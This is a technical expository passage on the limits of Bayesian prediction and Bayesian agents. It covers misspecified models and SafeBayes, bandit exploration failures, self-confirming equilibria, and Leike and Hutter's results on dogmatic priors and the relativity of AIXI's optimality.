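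When the conditions hold, forecasts can be excellent even though every hypothesis is false. In Shalizi's example, a source prints blocks of ones that always have even length, separated by blocks of zeros of any length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous ones. No such chain describes the source exactly, because once a block of ones is longer than the chain's memory, the remembered symbols don't show whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Chains with longer memories approximate the source arbitrarily well, so h is zero. The posterior never settles, because each chain eventually loses its weight to chains with longer memories, but the forecasts for the next symbol converge to the true probabilities. Throughout, the learner gives a positive probability to a single one between two zeros, which the source never prints.

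### Good log loss and bad guesses

The gap between log loss and other measures of success can persist even when the source is steady. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, study guessing a label, 0 or 1, from observed features. They show that a Bayesian learner's error rate can stay well above that of the best available classifier, however many examples the learner sees.

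In their construction, a fair coin decides each label. For example, one good classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and infinitely many bad ones are wrong 35 per cent of the time. The bad classifiers are all correct on 30 per cent of the examples, the easy ones, and on the other 70 per cent each guesses at random, independently of the others. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner treats each classifier as a hypothesis by assuming that it errs at some constant rate, whatever the features. This model excludes the truth, because on easy examples the bad classifiers all agree, which reveals the label.

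After m examples, a given bad classifier has a chance of about 2^(−0.7m) of having been right every time, so there is probably one with a perfect record among the first 2^(0.7m) or so. The prior falls slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for the k-th classifier, so this lucky classifier's small prior weight amounts to a penalty of about 0.7m bits. The good classifier has a large prior weight, but its errors add a penalty of 0.722 bits per example. For large m, the lucky classifier therefore has more posterior weight than the good one, by a factor that grows exponentially with m. It later makes errors, but as the data grow, other classifiers with perfect records replace it. The learner's error rate therefore ends up near 35 per cent instead of 20. The largest gap that Grünwald and Langford obtain this way is 16 percentage points, between error rates of 20 and 36 per cent.

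More prior weight on the good classifier doesn't help. The result holds for any weight below one, because the weight adds only a constant to a comparison in which both sides grow with m. Nor do the data lack the necessary information. Another method, which Grünwald and Langford prove consistent, scores each classifier by its observed error rate plus

√((ln(1/w) + ln m) / 2m),

where w is the classifier's prior weight, and picks the lowest score. For large m the good classifier scores about 0.20 and the lucky one about 0.49.

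The bound on log loss still holds. Over m examples, the mixture loses at most 0.722m bits, plus a term that grows like ½ log₂ m because the learner must also estimate an error rate. It loses at least one bit on each wrong guess, so its long-run average error rate can't exceed 72 per cent. Grünwald and Langford prove the limit this way, and an error rate of 36 per cent is well below it.

This example needs an infinite list of classifiers and a way of turning them into probabilities that its inventors concede is not always standard practice. Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in linear regression, one of the most common statistical methods. In their main experiment, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four input variables, plus noise, and the learner could choose among models with up to 50 variables. Every model assumed the same amount of noise at every data point, but coin tosses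 replaced about half of the points with "easy" ones, where the inputs and the outcome were all zero. The model with the right four variables still contained the best hypothesis, which had the correct formula for the average outcome and the correct overall noise level.

Over 30 runs, the Bayesian learner put most of its weight on models with far too many variables. Its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until about 100 data points. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the largest model had 100 variables instead of 50. Without the easy points, the noise was constant, and the learner did very well, with the extra variables making almost no difference.

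During the bad stretch the learner's log loss was lower than that of the best single hypothesis. After about 90 data points it was ahead by a margin that had a probability below e^(−30) under its own prior. For a single hypothesis with a constant noise variance σ², the expected log loss is the expected squared error divided by 2σ², plus a term that depends only on σ². At a given σ², a lower expected log loss therefore means a lower expected squared error. This doesn't hold for the mixture, because its variance can differ from point to point. Its predictions became very confident at the easy points, which lowered its log loss there by more than its poor predictions raised it elsewhere. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

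These failures don't contradict Berk's theorem and its successors, which require further conditions. Typically the class must be simple, for example with finitely many parameters and enough data to estimate them well, or convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its hypotheses. The regression models aren't convex, and a hundred data points are not many for 50 variables. Grünwald and Langford point out that if a class is made convex, the posterior may converge to the closest distribution in the larger class, which may classify worse than the best of the original classifiers.

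### Updating more slowly

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to let the data move the weights less. The posterior weight of ν becomes proportional to

w(ν) ν(x)^η,

where η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the weights never change. For machines A and B, each one multiplies the odds of A by 1.8 under Bayes' rule, and by 1.34 if η is 0.5.

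Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each η, it goes through the data in order and adds up the log loss that a hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior would have on average at each point. It then picks the η with the smallest total. Because this score averages the losses of single hypotheses instead of measuring the loss of their mixture, it doesn't reward hypercompression. In the regression with easy points, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points to reach a given error as it did with a correct model, as expected when half of the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, it was usually slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. An earlier theorem by Grünwald guarantees convergence to the closest hypothesis, but only for a posterior averaged over all the steps so far, and only if there is a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities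 that any two hypotheses give the same outcome. The regression models don't satisfy the second condition, so the evidence for SafeBayes on them is experimental.

A learner who cares only about log loss has no reason to switch to SafeBayes. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge this, and recommend the method for learners who care about squared error or need to judge their own accuracy.

Massari slows the updating differently, and the change can improve log loss as well. At each step the learner computes the Bayesian posterior but moves its weights only a fraction α of the way towards it. In the earlier example, the machine prints ones with probability 0.7. When B has nearly all the weight, Bayes' rule multiplies A's small weight by about 1.8 after each one and by about 0.2 after each zero, so ten typical symbols, seven ones and three zeros, roughly halve it. With α = 0.5 the factors are about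 1.4 and 0.6, and the same ten symbols more than double it. A therefore keeps regaining weight, the forecast stays between 0.5 and 0.9, and the average loss is lower than B's. Massari's condition implies the same result here for any α below about 0.89.

This depends on the hypotheses erring in different directions. If the machine printed ones with probability 0.95, A and B would both give ones too low a probability, and keeping some weight on B would only make the predictions worse. Shalizi points out that when all the models are wrong, a mixture gains from their diversity. For squared error, the mixture's loss equals the average loss of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Bayes' rule tends to destroy this diversity by concentrating on one hypothesis.

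Massari's rule never does much worse than Bayes' rule. For a finite list of hypotheses that treat the symbols as independent, its total log loss exceeds that of Bayes' rule by at most (1/α) ln(1/w), where w is the smallest prior weight. With two equally weighted hypotheses and α = 0.5, the excess is at most 1.4 nats on any sequence. Massari applies the result to a market in which two investors share the same hypotheses and see the same data, but one updates more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. The slow updater never loses all its wealth to the Bayesian, but the Bayesian loses everything to a sufficiently slow updater when the true frequencies lie between those of the hypotheses without matching any of them.

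For the first kind of slowing, nobody has settled how to choose the learning rate η. Grünwald and van Ommen found that estimating it from the data by a standard Bayesian method failed badly in their regression, but *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) still takes a Bayesian approach. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) selects the rate by scoring how accurately the posterior estimates a causal effect, and *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) uses a measure of the distance between distributions. These criteria serve different purposes and may select different rates. According to Jewson, even if the only aim is to match the posterior's width to the variation between repeated samples, one learning rate can't in general be right for every parameter.

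## Why does the predictor's guarantee not protect an agent that chooses its actions?

An agent with a Bayesian mixture is also a predictor, because it forecasts the percept that will follow each action it takes. These forecasts have the same guarantee as any other Bayesian predictor's. Take any policy π, and let the true environment μ have prior weight w. The probability of a history h is the probability that π picks the actions in h, multiplied by the probability that the environment returns the percepts. The first factor is the same for μ as for the mixture ξ, so dominance carries over to whole histories:

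ξ^π(h) ≥ w μ^π(h) for every history h.

The superscript marks the distribution over histories that π and the environment produce together. Over an infinite lifetime, the agent's total log loss is therefore at most ln(1/w) nats more than that of a predictor that knows μ, but an agent can stay within this limit and still choose badly at every step.

### What the agent learns about its own policy

Dominance implies merging, so the agent's forecasts of its whole future under π converge to the true probabilities. Leike turns this into a result about values. Discounted reward, scaled as before, lies between 0 and 1, so its averages under two distributions can't differ by more than the largest disagreement between them about any event. Merging sends that disagreement to zero. If V(π, ν | h) is the value of continuing with π in ν after the history h, then

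V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

with μ^π-probability one as h grows. This is on-policy value convergence: the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do approaches the truth. Hutter had proved a weaker version in 2005, in which the difference goes to zero in mean. Leike's theorem also covers learners whose forecasts merge only weakly, provided that the number of future steps that matter to the agent stays bounded, as it does when γ is fixed.

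To choose well, the agent has to compare π with the alternatives, so it needs V(π′, μ | h) for policies π′ that it isn't following. The theorem also applies to π′, but only on the histories that π′ would produce, and the agent is collecting the histories of π. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI likewise learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take.

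When a predictor does worse than μ, its losses are evidence for μ, but an agent can lose reward without getting any such evidence. Its policy can earn too little at every step while the percepts arrive exactly as the mixture forecast, in which case no weight moves towards μ. A predictor also doesn't have to identify the true hypothesis, because all its surviving hypotheses make the same predictions about everything it still has to forecast. An agent's surviving hypotheses are only sure to match on what its own policy will produce, so they can still disagree about which policy is best.

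Only underestimates of a policy's value can last, because an agent that overestimates a policy follows it and discovers the error. Suppose π is Bayes-optimal, but some other policy π′ would always do better in μ by at least δ. The agent's estimate for π eventually becomes accurate, and its estimate for π′ can't be higher, or the agent would switch. So the agent must keep undervaluing π′ by about δ or more.

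### Two arms

The bird with two levers faces a two-armed bandit problem. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and one pull reveals which. Let w be the prior weight on the case where lever B gives 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bird tried lever B at w = 0.2 but not at w = 0.1, so the threshold for trying it lies between those values.

Pulling B once and then keeping to the better arm is worth 1 if B is good and 0.6γ if it is bad. A Bayes-optimal agent tries B if

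w + (1 − w) × 0.6γ > 0.6, or equivalently w > 0.6(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.6γ).

The threshold is 0.130 at γ = 0.9 and 0.015 at γ = 0.99. Both hypotheses predict A's payoff with certainty, so pulling A leaves w unchanged and the agent faces the same decision at the next step. If w starts below the threshold, the agent never tries B.

Now let w be 0.05 and γ be 0.9, and suppose B is good. The agent values a trial of B at 0.563, less than the 0.6 it gets from A, so it keeps pulling A and loses 0.4 a step forever. Its forecasts are perfect throughout, since it expects 0.6 and gets 0.6, and its estimate of its own policy's value is exactly right. Pulling A gives no evidence about B, so after a million pulls the posterior weight of the truth is still 0.05.

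A predictor that starts from the same prior and sees B's rewards gives the first 1 a probability of 0.05. It loses ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and is certain of the truth from then on. Nats and rewards are different units, but the contrast remains if both losses are measured in reward. If the predictor lost 0.4 for every wrong guess about B, it would lose 0.4 once, while the agent loses 0.4 at every step.

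The bound on the predictor's extra loss changes smoothly with the prior weight w. Lowering w from 0.14 to 0.12 raises the bound from 1.97 to 2.12 nats. For the agent with γ = 0.9, the same change takes w below the threshold, and the agent's loss jumps from zero to 0.4 per step. The loss is the same for any weight below the threshold, whether 0.12 or one in a million.

A prior that errs in the other direction does the agent little harm. If w = 0.95 and B is bad, the agent tries B, gets nothing and goes back to A, losing 0.6 in total. The predictor again loses ln 20.

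The agent that refuses B acts optimally under its prior. Never trying B has a Bayesian regret of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, while trying it once has 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.057. If the agent met many such arms and one in twenty was good, it would do best on average to refuse them all. But if 0.05 is the wrong weight, the agent will never learn this from arm A's payoffs.

A sufficiently patient agent would try B in this case. At w = 0.05, a trial is worthwhile once γ exceeds 0.965. In general, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent, must exceed 1.5(1 − w)/w. That threshold is 28.5 steps for w = 0.05 and about 1.5 million for a weight of one in a million. For the same two weights, the bound on the predictor's extra loss is 3.0 and 13.8 nats, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/w, whereas the number of steps the agent needs grows with 1/w. Patience can also fail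 to help if pulling B might do permanent harm, because the calculation assumes that a trial loses only one step's reward.

A much cruder learner finds the good arm without any patience. It follows a rule that Laslier and colleagues analysed in 2001 and that Fudenberg and Levine (2009) describe in *Learning and Equilibrium*. The learner keeps a score for each arm, adds each payoff to the score of the arm that produced it, and picks arms with probabilities proportional to their scores. It has no beliefs about B that could stop it from trying B. If both scores start at 1, the chance of pulling B after t pulls of A is 1/(2 + 0.6t). These chances add up to infinity, so the learner eventually tries B with probability one. Laslier and colleagues showed that it converges to the better arm.

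### Learning that stops too soon

Bad luck can put even an agent with a sensible prior in the same position as the agent in that example. Suppose B now gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.9 if B is good and 0.1 if it is bad. The agent starts with equal weights on the two cases, and γ is 0.9. Each reward of 1 multiplies the odds that B is good by 9, and each 0 divides them by 9.

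At even odds that B is good, the agent tries it, because pulling B once and then keeping to whichever arm looks better after that is worth 0.689. At odds of one to nine it stops, because the trial would be worth only 0.585 even if one more pull were certain to reveal whether B is good. The agent gives up on B as soon as zeros outnumber ones. If B is good, this happens with probability 1/9, and the agent then loses an average of 0.3 a step forever. With γ = 0.99 it gives up only when there are two more zeros than ones, which reduces the probability to 1/81. For any fixed γ below one, the probability of giving up on a good B stays above zero.

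Economists encountered this problem in pricing theory. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price, chooses from a finite set of prices and maximises expected discounted profit. He asked whether this seller is certain to learn the true demand eventually. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, report the answer as "in general negative". The seller follows an optimal policy, so the failure to learn doesn't come from a mistake in planning.

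A seller who can vary the price continuously may still never learn the true demand curve, even though a slight change of price could bring some information. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, studied this case with two possible demand curves, both straight lines. According to Harrison and colleagues, McLennan showed that one can choose the lines so that an optimal seller has a positive probability of never learning which is true. The result depends on discounting, and it shows that such cases exist, not that they are typical.

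An agent can keep choosing an action that gives it no evidence about which hypothesis is true. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a customer offered the price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under one hypothesis and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. At p = 1 both probabilities are 0.5, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's beliefs. A myopic seller always sets the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. If the second hypothesis has weight 2/3, that price is 1, and the seller charges it forever. The seller then earns an average of 0.5 per customer, compared with 0.544 at the best price under the first hypothesis and 0.533 at the best price under the second, and this small loss continues indefinitely.

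Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's posterior weights converge under every pricing policy, though not necessarily to the truth. If the policy keeps the two hypotheses' predicted chances of a sale at least a fixed amount apart, the weights approach the truth exponentially fast. Two modified versions of the myopic rule keep the expected total shortfall bounded, however many customers arrive. An agent that keeps collecting informative data can thus have a guarantee much like the predictor's when there are only two hypotheses and a bad price does no lasting damage.

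Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, treat the problem more generally. An agent controls a random process with unknown parameters over an infinite future with discounting, and can give up reward now for information that may raise reward later. Under general conditions its beliefs converge to a limit distribution, but this distribution may not concentrate on the true parameter, so convergence doesn't show that the agent has found it. The optimal strategy leads to complete learning in some cases, but Easley and Kiefer also describe a class of examples in which incomplete learning is optimal.

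### Beliefs that play never tests

Game theorists call the state in which these agents get stuck a self-confirming equilibrium. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define it as a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept, also requires correct beliefs about what would happen off that path. The same paper gave conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must have the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, but Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample to that theorem and proved a version with a stricter condition.

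The agent that never tries the good arm B is in a self-confirming equilibrium of a game against Nature. Its beliefs are correct about A but wrong about B, and they make A the better choice. Fudenberg and Levine cited Rothschild's bandit as a reason to expect plausible learners to end up in such equilibria.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) distinguishes two versions of self-confirming equilibrium. In the unitary version, each player has a single set of beliefs, which is correct at every decision point that play reaches with positive probability. In the heterogeneous version, different individuals in the same role may hold different beliefs, each correct about the results of that individual's own strategy. For example, two agents with γ = 0.9 might start with weights of 0.12 and 0.14 on B being good. If B is good, the first pulls A forever and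 the second soon earns 1 a step. They keep disagreeing about B, although neither ever sees anything that contradicts its beliefs.

In one of their examples, a government chooses high or low redistribution, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Under high redistribution, the citizen doesn't invest and the government's payoff is 1.5. The government believes that the citizen wouldn't invest under low redistribution either, and that its own payoff would then be 1. In fact the citizen would invest, and the government's payoff would be 2. Because the government never tries low redistribution, it doesn't learn that its belief is wrong.

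Even when an agent gets data about the option it neglects, the data can mislead it. In another example, an international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Each unit of investment adds 3 to welfare under a monopoly and 4 under competition. Occasionally one government refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor puts everything into the other country. The agency sees that a country without a monopoly gets no investment, and concludes that monopolies are worth having. But if both countries dropped them, the investor would keep investing in both, and welfare per country would be 4 instead of the 3.3 that the agency observes on average under monopoly. An agency that knew the investor's payoffs could have worked this out without an experiment. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that self-confirming equilibrium leaves out such reasoning because it requires only that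 players' beliefs fit what they observe.

Fudenberg and Levine contrast these cases with a mistake the economist Robert Lucas warned about, in which a government adopts a bad policy because it trusts a relationship that the policy itself will destroy. The results then reveal that the belief was false, much as one pull reveals that arm B is bad. When players are impatient, a self-confirming error can persist indefinitely and do more harm than the kind Lucas described, but Fudenberg and Levine find that the reverse can be true when players are patient.

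They also measure the effect in laboratory games. A player's "knowing" losses are those the player could see from their own play and how others behave, while "unknowing" losses are those the player could discover only by trying other actions. In ultimatum bargaining, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. Proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as responders' knowing losses from rejecting offers. But subjects typically play only about ten rounds, so they have little reason to experiment. The results show that people forgo a good deal by not exploring, but they don't show that people would never learn.

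Patience helps here too, but it does not remove every false belief. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, model a population of Bayesian players who live for a finite time, meet at random and see only the moves in their own matches. When the players live long enough and give enough weight to future payoffs, the population settles into behaviour close to a Nash equilibrium. Very patient players experiment enough to learn what follows a single departure from the usual path of play. They can still hold false beliefs about play two or more steps away, even as the discount factor approaches one, because play reaches those points so rarely that an experiment there is worth little.

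## How can a prior hold an agent to a poor policy forever?

The bird with two levers had only two hypotheses, and it would have tried the second lever if it had been patient enough. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, yet AIXI still doesn't explore enough in the long run, even by a standard that allows occasional mistakes. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010, refuting a conjecture of Hutter's, and returned to the problem in 2013.

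*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two standards, both based on the gap between the best value any policy could still reach in the true environment and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over all steps so far goes to zero, so it can still make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they become rare. Under both standards, an agent that has entered a trap where every policy earns nothing counts as optimal, because the gap there is zero.

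No agent meets the strong standard in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In one environment, up gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives 0. With γ = 0.9, three downs in a row reduce the agent's value to at most about 0.36, so an agent whose value approaches 0.5 must eventually stop choosing down three times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, after that point, a third consecutive down gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The agent never makes that third down, so its history is the same in both environments. In the second, it receives at most 0.5 a step forever, while always choosing down would have a value of 0.81.

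Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets the weak standard across all computable environments. But for geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an incomputable agent with forced exploration that meets it in every deterministic computable environment.

According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. A variant of the bird's problem shows how this can happen. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.6. The bird's prior puts weight 1/2 on lever B never giving a reward, and weight 2^(−(T+1)) on B giving nothing before step T and 1 from then on, for T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal bird first tries B at step 3. If it gets nothing, the hypotheses that B starts giving rewards later have a combined posterior weight of 1/9. That is below the 0.130 that would justify another trial even if one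 pull revealed whether B would ever give a reward, so the bird never pulls B again. If B in fact starts giving rewards at step 10, the bird loses 0.4 a step from then on. The true hypothesis had a prior weight of 1/2048, so a predictor that watched B's rewards would lose at most 11 bits in total.

The prior weights add up to at most one, so each unsuccessful trial leaves less total weight on the untested hypotheses, while a trial still loses the agent as much reward as before.

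### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI fails in some environments, but not how badly. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Their construction starts from a universal mixture ξ, which gives positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class, and from any computable policy π. They define an environment ν that copies ξ for as long as the agent follows π. At the first action that π would not have taken, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, a fate they call hell. Since π is computable, ν belongs to AIXI's class too. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

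ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

It contains a fixed fraction of ξ, so it also gives every environment positive weight. The weights add up to less than one, which this theory allows.

The theorem applies whenever the agent has followed π throughout its history h and V(π, ξ | h), the value that ξ assigns to continuing with π, is greater than ε. Then π's next action is the only optimal action under ξ′.

The proof begins with the posterior. On a history that follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to the percepts, so ν(h) = ξ(h) and

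w(ν | h) = ½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε).

This number doesn't depend on h, so while the agent follows π, the weight of ν stays at its initial value and the weight of ξ stays at ε/(1 + ε), whatever the agent sees.

The two components also agree about the value of following π, so under ξ′ it is V(π, ξ | h), which is more than ε by assumption. They disagree about any other action. Under ν it leads to hell and has a value of 0. Under ξ its value can't exceed 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most

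[1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. The agent follows π for one more step and faces the same comparison again.

With ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of 0.990 and ξ a weight of 0.0099. Deviating has a value of at most 0.0099, even if ξ assigns probability 1 to maximum reward forever afterwards, so the agent keeps following any policy with a value above 0.01. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every 23rd step and 0 otherwise is enough to keep the agent on the policy once the mixture has learned the pattern. If rewards become rarer than that, the agent may deviate, and a single positive reward afterwards would permanently rule out ν.

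The agent still learns while following π. Inside ξ, weight moves towards the true environment μ as usual, and because ν copies ξ, the weights inside ν shift in the same way and at the same rate. If the data single out μ among the environments in ξ, the agent ends up with a weight of 0.99 on "μ, but with hell if the agent leaves π" and 0.0099 on μ itself. Its estimate of π's value also becomes accurate, by on-policy convergence. If π's true value stays clearly above ε, this accurate estimate keeps the agent following π.

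Making the agent more patient doesn't help here, although it would have helped the bird. The agent with a dogmatic prior expects to lose all future rewards if it deviates, not just the reward from one step, and the bound ε/(1 + ε) doesn't depend on γ.

### The price of the same prior for a predictor

This prior does not exclude the truth. If μ has weight w in ξ, it has at least (ε/2)w in ξ′, or w/200 for ε = 0.01. The setting is realizable, and dominance holds:

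ξ′(x) ≥ (ε/2) ξ(x) for every string x.

A predictor that uses ξ′ instead of ξ therefore loses at most log₂(2/ε) more bits over an endless sequence. For ε = 0.01, that is log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

Suppose a predictor forecasts the percepts while someone else chooses the actions. As long as that person follows π, its forecasts match those of ξ, apart from a fixed loss of 0.99 bits because the weights add up to only 0.505. When the person eventually departs from π and receives a reward, to which ν assigned probability zero, the predictor loses up to another 6.66 bits and ν's weight drops to zero. From then on, its forecasts are exactly those of ξ. An agent with the same prior never departs from π, so it never gets the evidence that would rule out ν.

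In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess. One policy, π, gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With γ = 0.9, its value never falls below 0.299, so once the mixture has learned how well π performs, a π-dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 keeps the agent following π. The agent then gets about 667 of every thousand guesses wrong, compared with about 500 for random guessing. For a passive predictor on a deterministic sequence, the same change of prior raises the upper bound on wrong guesses by at most eight.

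An agent with a horizon of 1, which counts only the next reward, stops following π. When the mixture is nearly certain that π's guess is wrong, the agent expects more reward from the other guess, even though that guess has only a small chance of earning one. It makes the other guess and earns a reward, which refutes ν. AIXI with this horizon does succeed at sequence prediction, and Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. An agent that looks a few steps further ahead also counts the rewards for the bits that π will get right, and won't risk losing them.

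The same construction can keep an agent on any bandit arm, or in any loop of states, with positive average reward. Leike and Hutter point out that it works not only on AIXI but on any Bayesian mixture over environments that react to actions, if the prior can be reweighted freely. They name one notable exception, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, where hell can't exist because the agent can always get from any state to any other. In that class, if the number of future steps that matter to the agent also grows without limit, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

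### The most and the least intelligent agent

For a Solomonoff predictor, the invariance theorem limits the effect of changing the universal machine to a fixed number of extra bits. No similar bound can hold for AIXI's rewards. Leike and Hutter show that, for any computable policy π and any margin, some universal mixture keeps AIXI's value within that margin of π's in every environment. Discounting makes this possible. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than one per cent of the total weight, so AIXI only has to copy π for 44 steps to come within 0.01 of π's value. Only finitely many histories are that short, and ξ gives π some positive value after each of them. If ε is smaller than all of those values, AIXI follows π for all 44 steps.

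This undermines a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to score a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ).

AIXI maximises V(π, ξ) by definition, so it gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same ξ. An agent that minimises expected reward under ξ gets the lowest. Computable policies can get arbitrarily close to that lowest score, for instance by storing the minimiser's first few dozen actions in a table. With a prior that is dogmatic about such a policy, AIXI also scores arbitrarily close to the minimum.

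One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Let a be AIXI's first action, and let ν be an environment where a leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the measure puts a weight of 0.99 on ν, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.99. Under a suitable measure, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

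Another argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, which Hutter had proved in 2002. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. If a rival policy is claimed to be better than some policy π, the two must choose differently after some history. One can then write a short program that reproduces this history, gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses as π would, and gives 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in this environment. The program needs to contain only that history and π's next action, so the proof works even if π is incomputable.

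Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no nontrivial optimality property left that is independent of the choice of universal Turing machine (UTM). They call AIXI a "relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM".

### The indifference prior

A different prior makes an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps indifferent between all policies. Such an agent gives no weight to rewards after step m. Let the actions be 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary universal machine so that it reads the first m bits of its program as a mask. If the k-th bit is 1, the machine flips the agent's k-th action before using it. If the bit is 0, the machine leaves the action unchanged.

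All masks of length m have the same weight. Whether the agent chooses 0 or 1, the underlying machine receives a 0 under half of the masks and a 1 under the other half. Each bit of the mask affects only one action, so what the agent learns about past flips doesn't help it with the next. Under this mixture the percepts of the first m steps are independent of the actions, and every policy is optimal, so the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

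Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it is built for a specific lifetime, so the theorem no longer applies if the agent lives longer while the machine stays the same. They compare this to the weakness of Solomonoff induction on short sequences.

### A simulated agent

Aslanides (2016) tested a dogmatic prior in a small grid maze in *AIXIjs*, a master's thesis with software for simulating AIXI and related agents. The agent started in a corner and received a reward of -1 for each step it stood still. Elsewhere in the maze, a dispenser gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 on each step the agent spent there. Under the agent's prior, the squares next to it were very probably traps, where it would receive -5 per step forever. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never earned a positive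 reward.

The prior's numbers nearly guarantee this outcome, so the run illustrates the theorem rather than testing it. The simulated agents also only approximate Bayes-optimal ones, typically planning six steps ahead using a few hundred random samples. In another of the thesis's experiments, agents that sought out improbable percepts and ignored reward collected more reward than the Bayesian agent with the same prior, which should have been impossible. Aslanides considered a quirk of the planner and a programming error as explanations, found both implausible, and left the result unexplained.

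*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports experiments with the same software in which every agent started from a uniform prior rather than a dogmatic one. The Bayesian agents still effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. On a larger grid, one of them explored much of the maze, settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. Orseau's theorem leads one to expect this kind of behaviour, though the short planning horizon may be partly to blame.

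### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

Nobody would deliberately choose a prior under which disobeying an arbitrary policy risks hell. If such priors are also very far from ordinary ones, an agent's designer can ignore them.

One measure of the distance between two machines is the length of the programs they need to imitate each other. Leike and Hutter calculate these lengths for their constructions. Running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes at most log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the program has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy π and the number ε, so it is short if π is a simple policy such as "always take the first action". A rule that accepts only machines with short imitation programs in both directions would therefore allow dogmatic priors for many bad policies. It would be better at excluding the indifference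 prior, where running the ordinary machine takes m bits, or a million bits for an agent with a lifetime of a million steps. The rule also requires a reference machine, and it doesn't settle which one to choose.

The prior does not have to be as extreme as 99 per cent hell. If ν has weight q and ξ has the rest, the agent expects at most 1 − q a step from deviating from π. If π earns 0.6 a step, the agent keeps following it whenever q is above 0.4, even if another policy would earn 1. At q = 0.41, using this prior in place of ξ increases a predictor's total log loss by at most log₂(1/0.59), or 0.76 bits.

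The best reason to think that ordinary priors are safe is that they should give promises and threats roughly equal weight. In a common programming language, a program for ν consists of a program for ξ and some code that compares each action with π's. If the extra code takes 100 bits, ν starts with about 2^(−100) of ξ's weight. A program that instead rewards the first deviation with 1 forever is about as long, so it starts with about the same weight. The dogmatic prior has to break this balance by giving one particular hell a very short code. This argument is not a proof, and it doesn't show that the balance survives once the agent has followed one policy for a long time. Leike and Hutter leave open which properties of a machine would rule out bad behaviour.

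The agent would keep following the poor policy even if it ignored every hypothesis less probable than, say, one in a billion, because hell is the most probable hypothesis under the dogmatic prior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the stakes are bounded, and the problem doesn't come from a tiny probability of a huge loss. With a small enough ε, the cutoff would make matters worse by removing the possibility that deviating is safe.

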